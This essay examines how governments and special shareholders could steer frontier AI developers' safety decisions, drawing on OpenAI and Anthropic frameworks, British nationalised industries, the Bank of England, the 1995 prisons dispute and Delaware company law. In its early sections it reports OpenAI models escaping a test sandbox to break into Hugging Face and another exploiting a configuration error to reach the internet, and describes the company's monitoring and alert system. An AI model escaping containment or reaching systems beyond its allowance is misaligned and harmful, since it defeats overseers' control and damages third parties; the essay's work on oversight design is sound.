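# How governments and special shareholders can steer a frontier AI developer's safety decisions without managing its operations

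## Who decides on safety inside an AI company, and who can influence them

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both companies have investors who expect a return, and at both, staff and executives make most of the decisions that affect whether a model could cause serious harm. A government, a foundation or a public-benefit body may want to steer those decisions while leaving managers to run the company day to day. Company law and public law offer several ways to do this, all of which depend on people being able to distinguish policy decisions from operational ones. Policy decisions set aims, limits or an acceptable level of risk for many later cases, and operational decisions carry out that policy in a particular case.

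### One model from plan to release

The decision to release a model attracts the most attention, but it comes after the developer has made a series of other choices. OpenAI faced most of those choices in 2026 with a model called Astra.

One of the earliest decisions is how much risk to accept. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. These figures define the size of the harm but not how likely it may be. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must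 "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so someone still has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a stop. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

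Someone must also choose the tests. OpenAI starts with automated ones and, where the results call for it, adds "deep dives" such as attempts by human experts or laboratory studies. A test shows only what the testers managed to draw out of the model, so OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The verdict is a judgement on all the evidence. In early August OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After more tests, it had concluded by 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). When Anthropic decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

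During training, engineers decide how to isolate the model and how closely to watch it. They usually isolate it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where it can run code without reaching anything else. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had widened its monitoring by August. Automatic classifiers inspect each fragment of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever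 it monitors.

Employees use a model before customers do, and it may already have broad access to the company's systems, so allowing internal use is a safety decision of its own. OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the wider internet, their internal chat and the company's code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model for long-running tasks, which then failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, used the failures to write new tests and improve monitoring, and then restored limited access. It now requires a safety review before a model passes from research to staff use, and another before release, under the procedure in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

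A developer can release a model with restrictions instead of withholding it. It can give trusted customers access first, block certain requests, or watch for misuse and ban the offenders.

The decision to stop can come at any point in this sequence. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause lasted two weeks for the models it meant to release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September another model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reported.

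The August pause also shows how much discretion a written rule can leave a company. OpenAI alone could decide whether its halt rule applied and what would satisfy it. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra at the time. It let some Astra work continue in environments that met its new security rules and kept much of the rest paused. It was also rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported that month.

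### Engineers, safety teams, executives and the board

Employees make most of these decisions without involving the board of directors. Engineers and researchers answer a 30-minute alert, and specialist safety staff sit above them. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the duties as modelling threats, running tests, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release.

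At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI openly says that its leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may decide without the panel's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

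Anthropic follows a similar order. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a regular Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release may go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that elects a majority of the directors. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

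An outsider who works through the board therefore tends to see a decision only after executives have made it, using evidence that their own employees prepared. This may not matter much for a yearly revision of thresholds, but it matters a great deal for an alert that someone has to resolve in half an hour.

### Shares, charters and boards

A share is a part of a company's ownership. It usually carries a claim on profits and a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and has a say in major strategic decisions such as a sale of the company. Investors who put in more money normally get more influence. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, cite the start-up NetScaler, where a single investment firm ended up owning 60% and the founder 3%.

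A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights, which it sets out in its charter, the founding legal document that binds shareholders and directors. Investors in start-ups typically take "preferred" shares, which often entitle them to choose one or more directors and to veto certain major steps. Anthropic used share classes for a different purpose. It created a class with a very small financial claim and the power to elect directors, and gave those shares to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A special shareholder is a holder like this, whose rights over the company are out of proportion to any money invested.

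The charter can also state the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A PBC's board can legally delay a profitable product for safety reasons, but PBC status alone does not determine when it should.

A board may also be unable to enforce a decision it has the formal power to make. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Within three days nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major partner, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back on 22 November, under a board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him. Fan and Nguyen read the episode as a clash between OpenAI's public mission and its commercial side. Anyone trying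 to steer an AI company through its directors faces a similar risk, because skilled staff and large investors can withdraw labour and resources the company needs.

### Why outsiders want influence without control

If a developer governs itself, the people who judge the risk also gain from going ahead. Anthropic describes some of its safety goals as potentially "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* linked the gap to pressure from investors in the company, which had listed on the stock market earlier that month. Competition also creates pressure to go ahead. The 2025 framework allows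 OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Self-government can still achieve something. OpenAI's pauses were expensive, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But each company decided for itself when to stop and for how long, and another chief executive could decide differently.

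One problem with handing safety decisions to the state is that it often lacks the expertise to make them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even researchers do not fully understand how these systems work, that developers change their models almost weekly, and that a central regulator is unlikely to adapt fast enough. In Ball's view, only the developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as making a model resist manipulation or monitoring its use. Ball was arguing against a central regulator, but the argument applies even more strongly to a government that tried to manage a laboratory itself. It does not hold for nuclear weapons, a subject on which the state knows more than the company. Much of the knowledge needed to assess whether a model could help build such a weapon is classified, and OpenAI accepts that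 nobody can study the question fully without it.

### Five kinds of influence

The most indirect method is to choose the company's directors. Whoever elects a majority of the board can eventually have the chief executive replaced, which gives them influence over every decision the chief executive makes. They cannot dictate any particular decision, because directors use their own judgement once in office, and replacing the board is a slow way to influence the release of a model due out next week.

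A veto over listed steps gives its holder precise influence over a company's decisions. A government may hold a veto through a golden share, a special share that lets its holder block certain company decisions. Other parties may hold a consent right, which bars the company from taking a listed step without their approval. The holder of a veto can stop a release but cannot use the veto to design a safeguard or make the company run a better test. The veto also covers only the listed steps, so if the list includes only release, the company can still let its own staff use the model.

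An owner or government can set written aims for a company. These may appear in the company's charter or in a remit, which is a written statement of aims and limits for a body that then runs itself. Written aims can shape thousands of decisions that their author will never see, but they cannot settle a hard case because the people who apply them also interpret them. For example, Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and sensible people could disagree about whether that supports a six-week delay. More detailed aims go out of date quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so setting the text gives an owner or government little power unless it also controls amendments.

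Outsiders need information to use the other methods well, though information alone gives them no authority over the company. A veto holder who sees only the company's own summary will find it hard to use the veto. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of Risk Reports, and the right to approve the reviewers. In November OpenAI agreed to let four independent organisations examine its models and safeguards from the inside, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reviewers like these can expose a weak safeguard and embarrass the company into fixing it, but they cannot order it to do so.

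A government can also use its public powers, such as laws, orders, lawsuits and the terms of its contracts, without owning any shares. These can bind every developer at once, which no shareholder can do, and they carry penalties. But officials may act only where a statute or contract lets them, and they need to know what to demand. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what it called a culture of putting growth before safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both want government to go further. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Amodei's proposals, which Mathur summarised in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would let regulators block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Officials with that veto would need to understand the evidence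 about as well as the company does.

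## The distinction between policy and operational decisions

Officials need much less technical knowledge if they set aims and limits and leave the company to decide how to meet them. British governments have relied on this division since the 1920s, in broadcasting, coal, railways, central banking and prisons. It has worked well at the central bank and badly in the prisons, and comparing the two gives some idea of how it might work at an AI company.

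### General directions to the nationalised industries

An early version of this distinction dates from 1927, when the British Broadcasting Corporation received its Royal Charter. The Postmaster General, the minister responsible, promised that its governors would be "absolutely masters in their own house" in daily work, and accepted some responsibility for general policy. *The Relationship Between Governments and Government-Controlled Corporations* (Bridges, 1964) describes how the idea spread. Its main advocate was the Labour politician Herbert Morrison, who planned a public board for London's transport. Five trustees chose the board's members, much as a trust now elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the minister had no general power to direct the board.

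Ministers kept more power when Labour nationalised coal, electricity, railways and gas after the war. Under the *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946*, the Minister of Fuel and Power appointed the chairman and eight other members of the National Coal Board. After consulting the board, the minister could give it "directions of a general character" on matters that seemed to affect the national interest, and the board had to obey. The minister also had to approve the broad lines of any programme involving heavy capital spending, and the board had to supply information and let the minister verify it. The board decided how to mine the coal, whom to sell it to and what to charge.

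Supporters of this arrangement expected directions to be public. In 1947 the minister, Emanuel Shinwell, reminded MPs that the board's annual report to Parliament had to mention any direction the board received (Hansard, 1947). Bridges recounts that Morrison thought publicity would protect the boards, because a board could answer an unwelcome request by asking for a published written direction and could decline to act until the minister gave one.

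In practice ministers issued almost no general directions. In February 1952 the minister, Geoffrey Lloyd, told the Commons that neither he nor his predecessors had given any to the coal, electricity or gas boards since nationalisation (Hansard, 1952). A later industry minister also answered "None" when an MP asked how many his department had issued, according to Hansard's *Nationalised Industries*. The same department did give some directions to the Post Office and British Steel between May 1979 and March 1981, on loan repayments, reserves, statistics and the form of the accounts (Hansard, 1981).

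An MP suggested to Lloyd, probably with some irony, that the lack of directions was a tribute to how well the industries were run. Tutton's less flattering explanation, in *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK* (2019), is that ministers preferred to influence the boards informally because they could then intervene often without having to defend it in Parliament. Tutton quotes the economists Vickers and Yarrow, who concluded in 1988 that "general guidance was rarely offered but specific interventions were common", the reverse of what Parliament had intended.

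Ministers exerted much of this influence in private conversations with chairmen, which critics called the "old boy basis". Railway fares were a typical subject. The railways' board was supposed to set them, but ministers had strong reasons to care about the size and timing of each increase, because the government wanted smaller railway deficits and worried about the effect of higher fares on its wages policy. Governments also got boards to run services at a loss that the boards would not have chosen to bear, and critics argued that an open subsidy would have been more honest.

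Morrison's protection worked only if the chairman was willing to use it. The minister who made the request also decided whether to reappoint the chairman and whether to approve the industry's next investment programme. A chairman who insisted on a written direction over fares might therefore lose a more important argument later.

Governments considered several remedies. In 1961 they began setting financial targets for the industries, in several cases as a percentage return on new capital, and Bridges thought this eased the suspicion of behind-the-scenes pressure. In 1976 the National Economic Development Office, a public economic planning body, proposed "Policy Councils" to stand between ministers and the boards, but the government rejected the idea. Two years later a White Paper recommended giving ministers the power to issue specific directions to boards (Hansard (1978)). This might have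 brought some of the informal pressure into the open, but the next government declined the power and promised to minimise its interference in detailed management (Hansard (1980)).

Privatisation in the 1980s and 1990s put independent regulators between ministers and the utilities. Tutton judges that this insulated companies from daily politics fairly well until the mid-2000s, when ministers wanted more renewable electricity, which was then expensive. Ofgem, the energy regulator, saw protecting consumers as its main duty, and ministers did not want to admit that their policy would raise bills. In 2010 Parliament changed Ofgem's duties so that cutting carbon emissions ranked alongside affordability. Ofgem had faced a choice between two aims, which only an open change to its instructions could properly resolve.

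### The Bank of England's remit

Parliament nationalised the Bank of England in the same year as coal, and the Treasury had a similar power to direct it. Section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, headed "Operational responsibility", removed monetary policy from that power. The main decision this left to the Bank was where to set interest rates, which affects mortgages and business loans across the country. A decision can therefore be operational and still be very important, provided that somebody else has already set its purpose.

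Parliament set the broad aims. The Bank must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. This wording puts price stability first, so the Bank does not have to choose between stable prices and faster growth when the two conflict.

The Treasury then writes to the Bank at least once a year to define price stability as a numerical target, and it publishes the letter. Since December 2003 the target has been 2% annual inflation in consumer prices. A Monetary Policy Committee decides what interest rate will meet it. Bank of England's *The BoE Act* describes the committee's original nine members: the Governor, two deputy governors, two members appointed by the Bank after consulting the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor for their relevant knowledge and experience.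 A Treasury official could attend and speak but not vote.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, what the committee intends to do and how long it expects inflation to take to return to the target. The Governor does not lose the job for missing the target, and the Treasury does not regain control of interest rates. Because the letter is public, people can check later whether the explanation was any good.

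The government kept an override for emergencies. Section 19 of the Act allows the Treasury to direct the Bank on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require it. The Treasury must first consult the Governor, then make a formal order and lay it before Parliament. The order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) counts this as one of four Treasury powers to direct the Bank, along with the older general power and another for securing compliance with international obligations. Ministers therefore keep plenty of formal authority, but on interest rates they can use it only publicly and on grounds they would have to defend.

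The arrangement works largely because economists broadly understand the Bank's instrument and its main target is a single number. A higher interest rate makes borrowing more expensive, which reduces spending and, after a year or two, slows the rise in prices. The official statistics office, which belongs to neither the Bank nor the Treasury, publishes the inflation figure every month, so the Treasury can tell whether the Bank is meeting its target even if it is no better than the Bank at forecasting. In coal, by contrast, the board had to supply the country at prices "best calculated to further the public interest in all respects", and no published figure showed whether it had done so.

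The division between policy and operational decisions becomes less clear when the instrument changes. In 2009, with interest rates close to zero, the Bank of England began buying large amounts of government debt. The Chancellor had to authorise the programme because the Treasury had agreed to cover any losses, so ministers again had some say in how monetary policy was carried out.

### What owners promise to leave alone

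Unlike central banks, most state-owned bodies are companies that sell something. The main international standard for them is the *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under these guidelines, governments should define each company's objectives, give it full operational autonomy in pursuing them, and avoid changing them in ways that outsiders cannot see. As owner, the state should set broad goals, including how much risk to tolerate, and then monitor the results. This is useful for a safety remit because it lets the owner decide how much risk is acceptable while managers choose the precautions.

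These are recommendations, and the OECD is slow to follow them up. Five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that, it reports to its governing council on how countries have carried them out. This would put little pressure on a government that preferred the old boy basis.

The United States adopted similar principles in a hurry when it rescued the carmaker General Motors (GM) in 2009. The government put about $30 billion of new money into the company's restructuring and received 60.8% of the new GM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). TARP was the government's financial-crisis rescue fund. The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2009) laid down four principles for owning shares in private companies:

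- The government would sell as soon as practicable.
- In exceptional cases it could set conditions before investing, including changes to the board.
- Once those were in place it would manage its stake in a hands-off, commercial way, with no government employees on the board and no control over daily operations.
- It would vote only on core matters, such as choosing directors and approving major transactions.

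The government exerted most of its influence before the third principle took effect. In March 2009 President Obama's administration made GM rework its business plan and asked the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. By the end of May GM had a plan that the administration would finance, which involved closing 11 facilities and idling three more. GM also agreed to build a new small car in an idled American factory. The Treasury gained the right to appoint the new company's first directors, except those chosen by a retirees' health trust and the Canadian government. An owner that has chosen the board and approved the business plan has less need to intervene in daily management.

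Even so, some of the conditions governed operational details. GM could not own corporate jets and had to file special reports, and the rescue programme limited executives' pay. In December 2012 GM bought back 200 million of the government's shares for $5.5 billion, which cut the government's stake to 22%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2013), the Treasury lifted the ban on jets and some reporting duties at the same time but kept the pay limits. The Treasury sold its last shares a year later.

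The case is encouraging because a majority owner under heavy political pressure mostly kept to its own rules. But restraint suited the Treasury, a reluctant shareholder that wanted to recover its money and exit. Someone who takes a special share in an AI company for safety reasons wants to stay, and will be tempted to intervene in individual decisions for as long as the company trains dangerous models.

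### The prisons dispute of 1995

Michael Howard, the Home Secretary, and Derek Lewis, the Director General of the Prison Service for England and Wales, came to disagree about where policy ended and operations began. The service had become an executive agency in 1993, meaning that it ran its own affairs under a written framework document while remaining part of government. Howard set policy, and Lewis was responsible for daily operations. Under the framework document, the Home Secretary would not normally become involved in daily management, but he expected to be consulted on operational matters that could cause "grave public or parliamentary concern".

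Six high-risk prisoners escaped from Whitemoor prison in September 1994, and three more escaped from Parkhurst in January 1995. Howard commissioned General Sir John Learmont to investigate. Learmont's report, published in October 1995, severely criticised security at Parkhurst and the leadership of the service. Howard dismissed Lewis the day it was published. He told the Commons that Learmont had not found that "any policy decision of mine, directly or indirectly, caused the escape" (Hansard (1995)).

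Howard held that he was accountable to Parliament for everything in the prisons, in that he had to give an account of it, but responsible only for policy. Judge Stephen Tumim, the Chief Inspector of Prisons, called this "a bogus distinction", The Independent reported. He argued that trouble in a prison always appears as an operational failure, so a minister who answers only for policy can take the credit when things go well and is never to blame when they don't. Jack Straw, speaking for the opposition, argued that the Prison Act of 1952 gave the Home Secretary all the powers over prisons and did not distinguish policy from operations, so the division rested on an administrative document.

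Howard had still been close to operations. Straw cited figures from Learmont's report showing that the service sent ministers 1,000 documents in 83 working days, including 137 full submissions. Howard replied that he needed information to answer to Parliament, and denied that ministers had generated the paperwork. Lewis claimed that he spent an average of an hour a day in meetings with ministers and others. Howard's records showed that he met Lewis about once a week.

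The fiercest argument was over a meeting on the morning of 10 January 1995, when Lewis told Howard that he intended to move the governor of Parkhurst, John Marriott, to other duties. Straw and Howard both drew on the official minutes in a Commons debate on 19 October (also in Hansard (1995)). The minutes show that Howard asked whether Marriott should be suspended instead and warned that a transfer would look like a "fudge". Lewis left the meeting for a time, then returned and kept to his decision. He later alleged that Howard had set him a deadline and suggested he might overrule him. Howard agreed that there had been a deadline, because he had to make a statement to the Commons that afternoon, but denied that there was any question of overruling Lewis. He pointed out that Lewis had told a parliamentary committee in January that the Home Secretary had not ordered Marriott's removal that day.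 "I was not entitled to give instructions: I did not," Howard said.

Howard may have been right about that, since the minutes contain no instruction. But they also show that a minister has little need to give one. The framework document entitled Howard to be consulted, and he could put his objections to an official whose job depended on him, a few hours before he had to face the Commons.

In the same debate, an MP, Alan Howarth, complained that women prisoners wore handcuffs or chains when they visited their children or went to hospital, and asked whether that was really not a matter of policy. Howard replied that women had been escaping under escort at twice the rate of men, so the service had decided to handcuff them, "as an operational matter, and without reference to me". Howard treated the decision as operational even though it set a standing rule for every woman prisoner under escort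 and traded their dignity against the risk of escape. Yet he had spent the morning of 10 January on what should happen to one governor, and he personally rejected Learmont's proposal for televisions in cells, on the ground that prison should be "decent but austere".

The Independent reported that the Home Office paid Lewis £220,000 plus costs in 1996 without admitting liability. When Straw became Home Secretary in May 1997, one of his first steps was to have ministers answer all parliamentary questions about prisons, which the Director General had often answered before (Hansard's *Written Answers To Questions* (1997)).

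### Four tests

These cases suggest four criteria for telling policy from operational decisions. It points towards policy if a decision governs many cases, was set before the case at hand arose, or fixes ends and leaves the means open. It points towards operations if the decision is small and reversible. The table applies these criteria to eight decisions.

| Decision | General? | Set in advance? | Fixes ends? | Small and reversible? | Who decided |
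|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2% inflation target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Treasury |
| One interest-rate change | No | No | No | Reversible, not small | Bank committee |
| A rise in railway fares | Yes | No | No | Reversible, not small | Board, under ministers' influence |
| Building nuclear power stations | No | Yes | No | No | Government |
| GM's small car | No | Yes | No | No | GM, as part of the rescue |
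| Ban on GM's corporate jets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Treasury |
| Handcuffs for women under escort | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Prison Service |
| Moving the governor of Parkhurst | No | No | No | Mostly | Director General, under pressure |

Only the inflation target counts as policy on all four tests. Moving the governor is more or less operational on all four, yet it caused the worst dispute of any decision here. So the tests can identify whose decision something is, but they won't stop a worried minister from intervening.

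In 1946 Parliament chose generality as the test, and ministers applied it strictly. Viscount Hailsham explained in Hansard that the government would answer MPs' questions about a direction only if the direction applied generally rather than locally. But generality alone is a poor guide. The rule on handcuffing women was general, and the minister never saw it. The nuclear power programme was a single project, though a very expensive one that the government justified as insurance against future energy needs. Few people would have wanted the electricity board to settle it alone.

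The easiest test for an outsider to apply is whether someone set the rule in advance, because checking takes only a dated document. The test also catches the kind of pressure that did the most damage in the nationalised industries and the prisons. If Howard had wanted governors suspended after serious escapes, he could have written that rule before the next escape and defended it in Parliament. The test's weakness is that people can also set petty rules in advance, as the ban on corporate jets shows.

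The third test explains most of the Bank's success, but it works only when the ends are few and ranked. Ofgem could not work out from its duty to consumers what to do about expensive renewable power. The Coal Board had to weigh efficient production against the public interest "in all respects". When the people who set the ends don't say how to trade them off, managers end up choosing between ends while appearing to choose only means. This happened with the handcuffing rule, because nobody had told the service how much dignity to give up for a lower escape rate.

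In the fourth test, reversibility seems to matter more than size. An interest-rate change affects millions of people, but the committee can undo it at its next meeting. A power station takes years to build and decades to pay off, which helps explain why the 1946 Act required the minister's approval for large capital programmes. GM's owner kept its vote on major transactions, and the US government's veto at U.S. Steel also covers mainly large steps that would be hard to undo. The prisons framework instead used "grave public or parliamentary concern" as its trigger. This measures how much trouble a decision might cause the minister, which is a poor guide to how much harm it might do. At Parkhurst, staff had been skipping basic security procedures, but this became a national scandal only when three prisoners escaped.

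I would not lean on any one of these tests.

A combination of two tests works better. A decision belongs with the owner or government if it sets goals in advance or would be very hard to undo. Under that rule, ministers decide the inflation target and the nuclear programme, while managers decide fares, interest rates, the use of company jets and who governs Parkhurst prison. The rule's fit with these cases is weak evidence for it, because the tests were drawn from the same cases. All four tests are also hard to apply to technical judgements about AI models.

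### What a written safety remit would need

A safety remit for a frontier AI developer would sit above the company's own safety framework and change less often. Tutton recommends that ministers' instructions to a regulator rarely change and include guidance on how to trade one aim against another. A remit would name the harms that matter and state how likely each is allowed to be. It would also rank safety against the company's other aims, as the words "subject to that" rank price stability above growth.

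The hardest part of the Bank's remit to copy is the measure. When inflation reaches 3.1%, little harm has been done and the Bank still has time to act. The number of AI catastrophes could stay at zero for years while the risk rose, and a letter of explanation would be little use after the first one. A remit for an AI developer would have to use near misses and precautions instead, such as how often models escape their sandbox, what share of training runs the company monitors, how quickly staff resolve serious alerts, and how models perform on tests that outsiders run. The company could game any of these measures. For example, it could improve its response times by making its monitoring less sensitive. Someone independent would therefore have to check the figures, as the minister could check the Coal Board's.

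A reporting duty is easier to design. OpenAI could decide whether its halt rule applied to Astra, but a remit would require a public letter after certain events, whatever the company thought of them. The chief executive would have a fixed number of days to explain what had happened, what the company would change and by when, leaving out details that could help an attacker. The remit's author could tell that a letter was due, or that the company had not kept last year's promises, without understanding the model.

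The override would follow section 19. Its holder would consult the company, then issue and publish a written order on grounds already listed in the remit. The order would lapse unless a second body approved it within a few weeks. For a government, the second body could be the legislature. A foundation or trust doesn't answer to a legislature, so it would need a substitute, such as a regulator or a court.

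None of this would stop the holder from pressing the company privately. Ministers had a formal power over the Coal Board from the start but found private persuasion more convenient. A remit could require the company to record every request from the holder about a live decision and to publish the record after a delay. The chief executive would also need the right to decline a request until the holder had published it in writing, as Morrison claimed the boards could. That right would be much more effective if the holder could not dismiss the chief executive for using it.

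## What company law lets a special shareholder control

A safety remit binds a company only if it is in a document that a court will enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law largely determines which documents qualify. Delaware lets a special shareholder hold almost any power over the board's decisions, but it matters a good deal whether that power is in the company's charter or in a contract.

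### The board's authority

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*§ 141. Board of directors*), a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. If the charter gives some of the board's powers and duties to another person, that person exercises them instead. Otherwise the directors must use their own judgement. Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally on behalf of the company and its shareholders.

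Shareholders can remove directors and vote on major steps such as a merger, but they cannot give the board orders. For a long time, it was also risky for them to use a contract to control the board's decisions. Under a test dating from 1956, Delaware courts struck down agreements about a company's internal governance if they substantially limited the directors' freedom to decide management policy. The test does not apply to ordinary commercial contracts, so a bank can lend on condition that the company pays no dividends, even though the board decides whether to pay them.

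### The Moelis case

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank and listed it on the stock market in 2014. The day before trading began, he and the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, adopting the annual budget, settling an important lawsuit and renaming the company. Moelis could also name a majority of the directors. By the time a pension fund challenged the agreement in court, he had sold most of his stake and owned about 6.5% of the equity, but he still had 40.4% of the votes.

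Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, struck down the consent rights. Laster is a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. The company had argued that every contract limits a board to some degree, so a court could not distinguish this one from a bank loan. Laster found the distinction easy here because the agreement was not part of any commercial deal, the board could not end it, and it covered nearly everything the board might want to do. Calling the consent rights vetoes would not have changed the result, because someone who can review every decision effectively makes those decisions.

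Laster considered the 18 rights only as a package and left open whether a shorter list would be lawful, so a single approval right over dangerous models might have been upheld even under this ruling. Moelis kept the right to propose directors and have the company nominate them, but he could not make the board recommend them to shareholders.

Moelis could have avoided most of these problems by putting his rights in the charter. Laster noted that the company could still issue him "a single golden share" carrying many of the same rights. The share's terms would become part of the charter, so section 141(a) would allow them.

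### Section 122(18) and the appeal

Agreements like Moelis's were common, and Delaware changed the law within five months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* added section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. The section lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions, will take them only with someone's consent, or will have its board act in a particular way. The company must get something in return, and the board sets the minimum. The contract still cannot contradict the company's charter or include a term that would be unlawful in a charter. The section also applies to contracts made before it took effect, except in lawsuits already pending or finished by then.

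Moelis's case was one of the pending lawsuits, so it continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court held that the consent rights were at worst "voidable", meaning that they took effect unless someone challenged them successfully, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. A "void" act is invalid from the start and nobody can repair it. A challenge to voidable rights must be brought within a reasonable time, and the fund had waited nine years, when the limitation period for a similar claim is three, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026). The court did not decide whether the rights had violated section 141(a), so most companies still depend on the 2024 legislation to make these contracts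 safe.

The appeal may matter more for what a charter can contain. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, a later case about similar rights at an insurance company, Laster (2026) inferred that a charter may give an outsider detailed control as well as a say over major transactions, and that no board power is so central that a charter cannot alter it. These conclusions rest partly on arguments that the Supreme Court did not take up, so a later court could narrow them.

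If Laster is right, Delaware law lets a charter give a special shareholder approval rights over operational decisions as well as policy ones. A charter could require the shareholder's approval for a new safety framework, or for every change to a sandbox. Any restraint would have to come from the people who draft the right and the shareholder who holds it.

### The same approval right in a charter and in a contract

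Suppose a developer agrees not to release any model that crosses a capability threshold without a safety foundation's written approval, and suppose ordinary investors hold nearly all the votes.

In the first version, the charter creates a separate class of stock with one share, which carries the approval right and is held by the foundation. If the investors want to remove the right a year later, the board must propose an amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Because the amendment would harm the rights of the foundation's class, that class also votes separately, and the foundation can block it.

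The investors might then try to merge the developer into a shell company whose charter has no such right. Delaware courts judge each legal method by its own rules, even if two methods have the same result. As Laster recounts, they refused to let one company cancel its preferred shareholders' accumulated dividends by amending its charter, but let another do so through a merger. The charter therefore needs to require the foundation's consent to mergers as well.

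If the developer releases a dangerous model without asking the foundation, the directors have broken the charter, and any who did so knowingly risk personal liability. The foundation can ask the Court of Chancery to order the model's withdrawal, and other shareholders could probably sue too. The court can make the developer switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A right to advance notice would let the foundation sue before the release, which makes it more useful than any remedy afterwards.

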